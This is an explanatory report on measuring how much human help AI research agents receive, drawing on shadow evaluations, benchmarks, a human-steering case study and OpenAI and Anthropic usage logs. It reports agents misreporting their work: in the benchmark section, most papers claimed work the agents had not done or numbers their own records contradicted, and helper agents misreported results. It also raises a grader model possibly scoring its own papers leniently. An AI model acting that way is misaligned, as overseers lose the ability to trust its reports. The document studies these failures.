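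The survey also misses some human help after launch, because its categories don't include choosing among outputs. It lists a topic or seed idea as the only human contribution to AI Scientist-v2, even though researchers filtered that system's outputs at each stage of the workshop experiment. A separate column records whether developers disclosed how they selected results, which they did for 16 of the 24 systems. It doesn't record whether a person or a program made the selection.

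Individual entries can also be unreliable. The full table lists approval of individual steps for Jr. AI Scientist, which conflicts with Miyai and colleagues' account of their own system. A shorter table in the same survey lists only the baseline paper for it. Ding and colleagues had a second person recheck some of their ratings, but not the ones for human entry points. The general pattern, that people usually supply the topic, is more reliable than the entry for any one system.

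### Failed runs, unrecorded help and typical results

Failed runs are the most obvious gap in published cases. The main article on The AI Scientist doesn't state how many ideas or papers the researchers rejected, and refers readers to a supplement for details of the filtering. Jr. AI Scientist is easier to judge because the reported scores cover all 18 of its papers, but the count still starts after the developers finished building the system.

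Help during development is harder to trace, because a log that starts at launch doesn't show it. Miyai and colleagues first had their system write each paper in one go, but the description of the method suffered, so they had the system write that section first. When it made mistakes copying numbers, they added a program that converted some of the results into finished tables. pAI/MSc likewise introduced debates between agents after a single agent kept settling on generic plans. Each change turned a human correction into a permanent part of the harness. Fei and colleagues count one-time fixes like these separately.

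People may also give help that nobody writes down, such as restarting a job overnight or tidying up a draft. Miyai and colleagues note that people edited some recent AI-generated papers by hand after the system had finished. Readers can't easily check for this help. Only nine of the 24 systems in the survey came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and even a record of the agent's actions might omit what people did outside the software.

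Developers choose which successes to publicize, so the best-known cases probably overstate typical performance. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of automated research, reports that fully automated systems can produce a paper for as little as $15. But it concludes that end-to-end systems have not yet consistently met the standards of major venues, and that generated ideas often turn out worse once someone implements them.

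### Disclosure formats

Case reports would be easier to compare if every developer answered the same questions. Agents4Science tried this in 2025 by requiring two checklists with each submission. One covered research methods and ethics, and the other asked authors to disclose how, and how much, AI was involved throughout the research. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 without review because they were incomplete. The other 253 are a much broader sample than a few well-known systems, but the authors described their own work and had to present it as AI-led to enter.

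A description of what AI did can also leave out what people did. An author could truthfully say that AI designed the experiments even if a person had corrected the design six times. A useful form would therefore need to include a question about corrections.

Ding and colleagues propose a checklist for reviewers that deals more directly with the human role. They ask for a list of human entry points, to expose hidden labor, and for the number of attempts and the rule for selecting among them. They also ask for code and for records of prompts, tool use and outputs that are complete enough to reconstruct a run, which a screenshot or a few chosen excerpts would not be. Other items cover whether the developers registered their hypotheses in advance and whether the system that made a claim was also the only one to judge it.

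This checklist would have revealed that the workshop experiment left out the number of rejected papers. But a list of where people intervened doesn't show how often they did so or what they contributed. In the larger duplicates project, the researcher intervened 13 times. The survey's categories would record only "topic" and "per-step approval", leaving out her method corrections and the change to the question.

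A more informative format would list human actions by research stage, separate those before launch from those after it, and include the text of each message and the number of rejected outputs. Developers could automate some of this. In pAI/MSc, for example, people steer the system through the software's own control channels, so the software could save each instruction with a timestamp. Developers would still have to record help given outside those channels by hand.

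The table below summarizes what people did in the four projects or, for pAI/MSc, what its creators expect them to do. "Not disclosed" means the developers did not report the detail. "Not in article" means the detail is missing from the main article on The AI Scientist or from Anthropic's summary, but may be in the supplement or the original April study.

| Stage | The AI Scientist (workshop papers) | Anthropic's alignment project | pAI/MSc | Jr. AI Scientist |
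|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | Gave the workshop theme; filtered ideas | Chose the problem | Supply the hypothesis | Chose three baseline papers |
| Design | Listed example datasets in the prompt | Wrote the scoring rubric; agents designed the experiments | May change the direction or constraints | None reported after launch |
| Build | Checked the code without changing it | Not in article | May add files and instructions | Adapted the baseline code before launch |
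| Run | Filtered experiments; repairs not in article | Not in article | May pause, redirect or resume a run | Repairs not disclosed |
| Analyze | Judged whether the code implemented the idea | Not in article | Check novelty and correctness; repeat a key experiment | Compared papers with code and results |
| Communicate | Wrote guidelines for each section; made no edits | Not in article | Revise the abstract and other important sections | Wrote general instructions; the system wrote the papers |
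| Choose what to present | Picked three of "many" papers | Not in article | Decide whether to publish | Picked three of 18 papers |
| Number of interventions after launch | Not in article | Not in article | Target of at most 10 steers; actual number not disclosed | Not disclosed |

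## Experiments that limit or vary human help

A published project shows what people did, but not what would have happened if they had done less. Experiments can test this by keeping human help close to zero or by adding some partway through and comparing the results.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents with a method they call shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central research question of a strong paper that isn't public yet and writes its own paper without seeing the original. The original authors then grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

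Shadow evaluation avoids some problems with other tests. Most benchmarks need a score that software can compute, which rules out many research questions. Blind peer review can handle open questions, but it is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. In a shadow evaluation, the graders have spent months on the same question, and the agent can't find their answer online.

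Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, whose authors include researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The TabPFN paper, whose authors include a University of Toronto researcher, concerns models that make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they were given. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

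The research questions contained no hints about promising solutions, but the briefs still contained a lot of guidance. The Personas brief listed three things the agent should produce. The TabPFN brief explained why existing alarms were unsuitable and required a method that took advantage of something specific to this type of model. People had therefore set the direction and done a little of the design before launch.

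Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. The agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, a separate budget for GPUs, its own virtual computer and open access to the web. It could check how much time and money remained and delegate work to other agents. One of those agents acted as a reviewer and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The main agent could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

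### What people did during the runs

Kirgis and colleagues allowed themselves to change the harness only in ways that would help with machine learning research in general. They report three interventions:

- They fixed a bug in OpenClaw that crashed the agent's sessions.
- They extended the original five-day deadline by 24 hours.
- They asked the agents to rewrite their papers because the text was too hard to understand.

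They also mention logistical help, such as providing credentials and setting up a repository, so a raw count of every small act could be higher than three.

The bug fix made the software reset a crashed session and point the agent back to its files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, so without this one repair, a person might have had to restart the agents 19 times.

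The deadline extension is harder to classify. The agents had submitted drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. The extension gave them an extra day but no research advice, and the Personas agent used it for a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed. A strict rater could call the extension steering because it changed which experiments the agent ran, while a more lenient one would note that the agent chose the experiment itself.

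Kirgis and colleagues also built some help into the harness. In pilot runs, the agents had stopped exploring ideas too early, so the researchers barred them from starting to write for 48 hours unless a helper agent decided they had explored enough. The Personas agent still stopped early, settling on an approach after five of its planned 42 hours of exploration.

### Why the authors rejected both papers

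The lead authors graded the papers as follows:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The TabPFN agent considered and dismissed six approaches within the first 14 hours. It then argued that an alarm based on the model's internal workings couldn't outperform one that didn't use them. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since a few failed attempts don't show that every other attempt would fail. The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a repeat of published methods. This alarm scored 0.76 on artificial data and 0.60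 on real data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The Personas agent picked five traits, including "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. It measured each trait mainly by how often the model used words associated with that trait. But the agent had trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the score could rise just because the model had copied the vocabulary. David Africa, one of the original authors, called the measure "weak and potentially circular". Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

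The agents did much better at engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, but they didn't. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. An evaluator who looked only at coverage would call both projects end to end, since each agent took a question through to a paper.

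The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later identified. For example, it warned the TabPFN agent that six failed measures did not prove its negative claim. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

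More money or more reviews would therefore probably not have saved these papers. A supervisor who read the early results could have told the agents in one sentence to abandon their approach. But nobody tested this, and the agents might have chosen an equally weak approach the second time.

### The second model and the limits of the study

OpenClaw, rather than the model, could have caused the failures, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The agent had the same time and model budget. If it stopped early, the software sent the paper to another copy of the model for review and then resumed the work.

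This run failed in similar ways. The experiments were too small, and the paper contributed nothing new. The agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It did find a real dataset that changed naturally, whereas the earlier agents had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. These assessments come from Kirgis and colleagues, who don't report a grade from the TabPFN authors.

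In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had used the same harness, OpenClaw, with an older Claude model, which built and released an iPhone app autonomously. The harness alone is therefore less likely to explain the rejected papers, although building an app may be easier than producing a new research result.

Kirgis and colleagues ran only five projects, including two pilots, all on the same two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward its negative claim. The agents also had six days for questions that had taken people months. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Fable 5, the strongest Anthropic model available at the time, because Anthropic had limited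 its abilities in frontier AI research.

Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this, and they recruited coauthors with other views. Those coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got locked into their first idea. The faults in the papers are easy to check and don't depend much on anyone's views. The broader conclusion that current agents can't do open-ended research is less secure, because it rests on two questions and two models.

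### Benchmarks that allow no human help

Benchmarks can include many more runs, though usually with less careful grading. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* from five papers that received special recognition at leading AI conferences in 2025. They removed each paper's new method and kept its data, its scoring programs and the older methods it was compared with. An agent then had to invent a method that beat the older ones. Each task had one main goal and several smaller ones, making 39 in all.

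An agent based on GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the older methods in one of 15 runs, and that run also beat the method the human researchers had published. On average, though, the agent completed only 26.5% of the smaller goals, and its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Someone who saw only the successful run would think the agent was better than the experts. Knowing the number of interventions wouldn't correct that impression, because there were none in any of the 15 runs.

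The 1-in-15 rate is out of date because GPT-5 is no longer close to the best model. In a more recent benchmark, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They asked scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas that would follow on from the scientists' own papers. The fields included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and all the work could be done on a computer. Each agent attempted 15 projects, for a total of 135 papers.

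The brief in this benchmark gave the agents more help than the shadow evaluations did. It contained the scientist's idea, the original paper with its code and data, and every condition the graders would later check. People gave no research help after launch, but software relaunched an agent up to five times and prompted it to assess whether its work was complete.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper reported work that the agent hadn't done or numbers that its own records contradicted. Lee and colleagues also found that agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely went back to try another approach, and reduced the scope of their projects. The last two problems resemble what happened in the shadow evaluations, but Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results there. Helper agents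 misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to double-check them and caught every case.

*Into the Unknown* failed any paper that missed a single condition. The grader, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the agents being graded, and it passed the integrity check most often, on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four and the other agents on none. Astra's papers may have been more honest, or Astra may have graded its own papers more leniently.

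Automatic relaunches also show how the same help can be counted differently. According to a note on the public PostTrainBench leaderboard, a person told the GPT-5.5 agent to continue each time it stopped early. Those messages count as interventions, but they wouldn't if software had sent them, as it did for Lee and colleagues.

The results look better in Fujimura's project, where the agents chose their own research questions and received no research advice after launch. He had two AI models each review the five finished papers twice. Gemini 4 Argon rated all five good enough for a workshop, with an average score of 5.4 out of 10. Muse Wonder's scores averaged 4.1, and it never rated a paper good enough for a main conference. Both rated correctness much higher than novelty.

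These grades are hard to compare with those in the shadow evaluations because AI reviewers may be too generous. One of the outside tools that Kirgis and colleagues made available recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected. Fujimura's results suggest that agents can write correct papers of modest interest without help, but a human expert might have graded the papers lower.

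### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what AI systems can do without help is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes successfully half the time. Task length is how long people took when they timed themselves doing the task. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

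The hours describe how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI system runs. An agent might finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes, or spend 20 hours on a task that would take a person two hours. Zimmer and colleagues reported an unattended session of over 20 hours, but this is not evidence of a 20-hour time horizon.

A research project also consists of several tasks, and an agent can fail at any of them. Suppose an 80-hour project has five tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at each one. If the chances are independent and the agent can't retry, its chance of completing the whole project is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An agent that noticed its failures and tried again would do better, but noticing them is difficult in research because a failed experiment and a disproved hypothesis can look the same.

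The tasks also have known goals, and agents can be extremely good at such work. In another of its tests, Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. As in Anthropic's alignment project, the agent gets a score after every change. The agents in the shadow evaluations got only reviews, which they could answer with caveats. A rise in the time horizon is therefore good evidence that agents need less help with defined tasks, but weaker evidence that they can decide which tasks a project needs.

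### Five minutes of human steering

These experiments all kept human help near zero, so they can't show how much an intervention would have added. Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* comes closer to showing this, but Prolific recruits people for online studies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human input is valuable.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.7 had the narrow task of finding a better way to train a small language model to give answers that people prefer. The training data were pairs of answers, each labeled with the one that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had judged better. The agent used autoresearch, a loop created by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In each round, it changed the training program, trained the model for about ten minutes and kept the change if the score improved. The score was the share of new pairs on which the trained model agreed with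 GPT-4's label. The untrained model scored 0.500 by definition.

The loop ran for eight hours and 50 rounds, five of which failed before the agent started. Its final recipe scored 0.492, slightly worse than no training. The agent had briefly reached 0.508 but couldn't repeat the result.

A researcher then opened a new session with the same model, gave it the results of all 50 rounds and asked it to review them and propose something untried. Claude suggested using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and keeping only pairs in which one answer was clearly better. The new recipe scored 0.628. Without another prompt, Claude proposed a version with more added weights, which scored 0.648. The researcher's guidance took about five minutes, including a check of the proposed recipes.

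Prolific retrained the models on the full data and had 305 participants compare their answers without knowing which model had written them. They made 1,507 judgments, covering every pair of the five models:

| Model | Origin | Automatic score | Preferred over the untrained model (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | No training by the agent | 0.500 | Not applicable |
| A | Standard recipe in the loop | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2 to 61.0) |
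| B | Loop's final recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2 to 60.8) |
| C | First recipe after steering | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6 to 74.2) |
| D | C with more added weights | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9 to 67.9) |

The intervals for A and B include 50%, so people may not have preferred them to the untrained model. C and D were clearly better than it. Participants ranked C first overall, although D had the higher score. The two were too close to separate when compared directly.

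The researcher didn't supply the idea. After about ten rounds of the loop, Claude had listed LoRA as worth trying, but it didn't try it in the next 40. The request to take stock seems to have made it reconsider options it had noticed and dropped. Many people with no special knowledge of the task could have sent the same message.

But the comparison can't show that a person was necessary. The second stage also began with a fresh session and a different harness, and the model saw all the earlier results at once, any of which could have helped. Prolific didn't try an automatic message with the same wording, a new session without the request, or a longer run of the original loop. It also ran the loop only once, and C combined two changes, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from LoRA. Prolific acknowledges this was one case study rather than a controlled experiment, and suggests building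 regular requests to take stock into the loop itself.

Similar messages don't always work, as the two requests for bolder ideas in *Pando* showed. If Prolific had stopped its loop at a different point or repeated the study ten times, the five minutes of steering might have looked much less valuable.

### Who chooses the better next step

Human steering can also make research worse. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It selected 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

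Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic treats the rise as an early sign that its models are getting better at research judgment. It warns that the comparison doesn't put models and people on equal terms, because it deliberately chose moments when the person could have done better.

A footnote in the same article shows how much the selection matters. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose that figure applies to Mythos Preview, that the two samples represent all research decisions, and that s is the share of decisions on which people take a detour. The model's overall rate of wins would be:

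0.64s + 0.20(1 − s)

If people took a detour on a quarter of their decisions, the model would win 31% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if they took a detour on more than 68% of them. Anthropic doesn't report the real share of detours. The judge was also a Claude model, and nobody carried out the steps the models suggested, so a step that looked better might have failed in practice.

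The results still matter for counting interventions, because each of the 129 detours was a human decision about research that a log would record as steering. An agent could have a high count partly because its supervisor kept sending it in the wrong direction. In that case, fewer interventions would improve the research.

### What one intervention is worth

The value of an intervention is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it:

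value = expected quality with the intervention − expected quality if the agent continues alone

Both terms start from the same moment in the same project. Prolific measured something like the first term but had no good estimate of the second, because it stopped the loop before steering the model. Anthropic compared two choices from the same moment, but only by a judge's opinion. Kirgis and colleagues let their agents continue with almost no human help and never tried the alternative.

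Even so, these experiments suggest why a few interventions can account for most of a result. An agent turns a short instruction into hours of work, so an instruction that changes the approach affects everything that follows, and an early change matters much more than a late one. The Personas agent settled on its approach five hours into a six-day project, so a correction at that point could have redirected about 139 hours of work, while the same correction four hours before the end would have been almost useless. In the larger duplicates project, the change of question affected the remaining 17 hours of the agent's work.

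People also tend to intervene when something has gone wrong, which makes their interventions more valuable than messages sent at random times. Prolific's researcher stepped in after the loop had made no lasting progress in 50 rounds. The result doesn't show that every five minutes of steering would add as much, or that five interventions would add five times as much. Once the agent has found a good approach, another request to rethink it could do harm.

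Rerunning a project without the intervention would provide the missing comparison. A better experiment would continue the project from the moment the agent gets stuck in four ways: with no message, in a fresh session, with an automatic request to review its progress, and with a specific suggestion from an expert. If the automatic request worked as well as the expert's suggestion, developers could add it to the harness and remove the human intervention without losing quality. If only the expert's suggestion worked, the expert would be contributing research judgment that the agent lacked.

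Automatic messages may not be enough, since the agents in the shadow evaluations received repeated AI criticism and never started over. But the AI reviewers mostly pointed out faults in a draft. Prolific's researcher asked for something new, and an agent may respond differently to that.

Cost will limit how often anyone can run this experiment on a realistic project. With five runs of each version, testing a single intervention would take 20 runs. At up to $3,000 per run, the model alone could cost $60,000, and GPUs and expert graders would add to that. Small tasks like Prolific's are much cheaper, so most estimates will probably come from them. But in those tasks the agent can already see from its automatic scores when it is making no progress, which a supervisor often has to notice in open-ended research.

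## Usage logs from AI companies

AI companies can study records of their own researchers' sessions with agents, which is cheaper than running experiments. A session log contains the person's instructions, the agent's commands and output, and any other messages between them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used AI systems to measure autonomy from internal work records. These records cover far more ordinary work than an experiment could, but nobody controls which tasks people delegate or how closely they watch the agents, so a change in measured autonomy can have several causes.

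### OpenAI's September report

For its September 2026 report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier" to judge whether its coding agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The term suggests that the classifier was itself an AI agent that could look for evidence of what had happened. OpenAI grouped the tasks by difficulty, using its estimates of how long a person would take, such as four to eight hours. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several of these groups.

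The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeeded, 20 clearly failed and 40 had uncertain outcomes. The reported success rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended research, since it is easier to confirm that a program runs than that an interpretation is correct.

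OpenAI's success chart also omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This prevents a few sessions from producing a misleading trend, but it may remove some of the longest tasks. OpenAI calls anyone in its research organization a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so some of the tasks were probably engineering or administration.

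The report's main evidence about human help is that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved one or more interventions. OpenAI presents this as a sign that agents still need "significant human steering", but the post doesn't define an intervention. In the larger duplicates project, a classifier that counted every message after the first prompt would count the four answers, the two method corrections and the changed question. It might miss the server restart and the choice among drafts, because the researcher could do both outside the session. Counting tasks with "one or more" interventions also puts a task with a single clarification in the same group as one with 15 corrections.

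Longer tasks also give people more chances to step in. Suppose a person has a 12% chance of intervening during each hour of human-equivalent work. The chance of at least one intervention is then 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%, for a three-hour task, and 1 − 0.88⁶, or about 54%, for a six-hour task. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, but interventions in over half of long tasks would also fit an agent that needed help at the same hourly rate on short and long tasks.

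### Combining success with intervention

A success rate and an intervention rate are each misleading alone. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of tasks and people helped with 55% of those successes. The share of all tasks that the agents completed without help is:

intervention-free success = success rate × (1 − share of successes with an intervention) = 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5%

Someone who saw only the 70% would think the agents finished tasks alone more than twice as often as they did. The two rates can also move in ways that hide a decline:

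| Scenario | Success rate | Successes with an intervention | Intervention-free success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70% | 55% | 31.5% |
| More success, more help | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Less success, less help | 60% | 40% | 36% |

The agents in the middle row have the highest success rate but complete the fewest tasks alone. They might still suit a company that cares mainly about getting work done.

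The intervention rate in this formula applies only to successful tasks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that people had to step in on more than half of all four-to-eight-hour tasks, which OpenAI's finding doesn't support. In the starting scenario, people helped with 38.5 of the 70 successes in every 100 tasks. Their overall intervention rate could therefore be anywhere from 38.5%, if they helped with none of the 30 failures, to 68.5%, if they helped with all of them.

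Intervention-free success can also underestimate what agents can do, because people sometimes help when they don't need to. If help never turns a success into a failure, the agents in the starting scenario could have completed between 31.5% and 70% of the tasks alone. Narrowing that range requires rerunning some of the helped tasks without help.

### The November update

In November 2026, OpenAI published new figures on how often agents complete tasks "on their own". From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

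The report's summary doesn't define "on their own". TechRadar takes it to mean that agents completed the tasks without human intervention, in which case 35% is already the rate of intervention-free success. But the phrase could mean only that an agent carried out the task, and then some of those successes may have involved human help. If people helped with 55% of them, the intervention-free rate would be 0.35 × 0.45, or about 16%.

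Success also varied with the type of work. TechRadar lists success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, at 79%. Success rates were generally higher for monitoring, explaining or reporting on work than for building things.

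### Agent-workdays

OpenAI also measures how long its agents run. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so a researcher who runs four agents for eight hours each uses four agent-workdays. Before June 2026, OpenAI's research organization had less total agent runtime than human labor. By mid-August it had 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the figure in the November report was 5.7. According to the iXBT article, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least 16.

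The number of agent-workdays per human workday limits how much attention each agent can get, but it doesn't measure autonomy, because the agents may need constant help while they run. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who did nothing but supervise for an eight-hour day could give each agent-workday about two and a half hours. At 5.7, she could give it 84 minutes. Actual supervision time must be lower, since researchers also have meetings and work of their own.

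The cost of running agents rose along with their use. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, at OpenAI's customer prices. Spending could rise because agents became more useful, or because researchers ran more attempts at each task and kept the best one. A count of interventions would differ little between these two cases.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

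Anthropic rates types of work rather than individual sessions. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The index uses Epoch AI's automation levels, from AL0 to AL5.

凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes how Anthropic measured automation in its AI development work. The company sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages. It organized them into a hierarchy of 542 types, with 378 at the most specific level, each covering about 40 sampled tasks on average. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

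In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at "collaborates" (AL3) or above, so more than 64% was at exactly AL3, where people still make the decisions and join the pieces together. Anthropic reported that no measured subset of the work was fully autonomous.

AL4 sets no limit on corrections, so the 26% is not a rate of success without intervention. The larger duplicates project might well count as work that Claude led, even though people intervened 13 times. Readers therefore can't use OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures to tell which company's agents are more independent.

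The share of work that Claude leads also depends on how much weight each type of task gets, which 凤凰网 doesn't explain. Suppose that each month a team spends ten minutes monitoring each of 90 training runs and eight and a half hours designing each of ten experiments. Claude leads all the monitoring but none of the design. Its share is 50% if the two types count equally, 90% if every task counts equally, and 15% if tasks are weighted by hours.

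A small improvement can also cause a large jump in the index, because AL4 requires the AI to complete "most" of a task. Suppose that in a quarter of equally weighted task types, AI did 48% of the work in February and 52% in August, and nothing changed in the rest. The share at AL4 could rise from zero to 25%, although AI's share of all the work would have risen by only one percentage point. The actual improvement at Anthropic was probably larger, but its size can't be determined from the published shares.

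### Companies that grade themselves

Both companies choose the records, write the definitions and run the AI systems that do the rating. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research center at Georgetown University, says the available evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A company might want to bias the numbers in either direction, since high automation could impress investors but alarm regulators.

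Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. Using a separate Claude model as the rater helps if the first model would otherwise grade its own findings, but the two may share blind spots. For example, if both tended to overlook help that people gave in a meeting, the separate rating would repeat the mistake.

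The company also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organizations. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that their access to internal systems and data would be comparable to that of employees. They could then rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Each task would need several raters, since the two people who rated systems for Ding and colleagues agreed on only half of the autonomy levels. Even with that access, their evidence might not be published. Most of the decisive evidence in METR's recent outside assessment of Anthropic was redacted, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

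### Sessions that are parts of projects

A researcher can direct a project closely without intervening in any of its sessions. Suppose she divides a study into ten sessions and uses the result of each one to write the brief for the next. Each log shows one prompt, no interventions and a successful task. But if the project launched with the first session, she made nine steering interventions, one before each later session. She can also abandon a failed session and start again with better instructions. The logs would then show one failure and one success without interventions.

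OpenAI could reduce this problem by linking each project's sessions and counting from the first launch. But its published results on task success only cover tasks of up to a few hours. The agents in the shadow evaluations did many tasks of that length well and still produced papers that experts rejected.

Even so, logs of short tasks can help check forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such logs are better evidence than benchmarks because real work is messier than tasks that software can grade. He reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than in the *AI 2027* scenario or in extrapolations from METR's time horizons.

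OpenAI's logs and METR's estimates differ in level as well as trend. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview would succeed at half of the tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The figures come from different models, and both depend on estimated human completion times, which OpenAI used for its tasks and METR used for most of its longest ones. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents badly specified tasks that no benchmark would include. But such tasks are common in research, so a forecaster shouldn't dismiss the gap as an error in the logs. Naam couldn't make the same comparison for Anthropic because Anthropic hasn't released similarly detailed data.

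### Changes in the mix of tasks

Success rates can rise because people give agents easier tasks. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring tasks, at which agents succeed 79% of the time, and tasks that involve writing code to serve models, at which they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, the overall success rate is about 36%. If monitoring grows to 60% of the tasks, the overall rate rises to about 57%, even though the agents are no better at either kind of work.

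OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, and its September report contains signs that they did. In January, agents produced more research and infrastructure code than any other category of text. All categories grew by August, but OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring, where agents now have some of their highest success rates. Sorting tasks by length doesn't correct for such a change, because tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in how well they suit an agent.

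The bias could also make progress look slower than it is, because people may delegate harder tasks as they come to trust agents. OpenAI says that higher-level and longer tasks became more common. It could correct for this shift by calculating what the October success rate would have been with March's mix of tasks.

The index has a related weakness. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues that the fraction of work done by AI is a relatively useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. For example, a company might have 100 tasks, all led by people, and then use AI to take on 35 extra tasks that it would never have paid anyone to do. AI would then lead 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but people would still lead the original 100.

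Anthropic's list of tasks comes from July 2026. If the company also used this list for February, the comparison is fairer because the mix of tasks stayed constant. But the list would leave out tasks that people did in February and had stopped doing by July, and include tasks that became worthwhile only because Claude could do them.

### Fewer interventions because people check less

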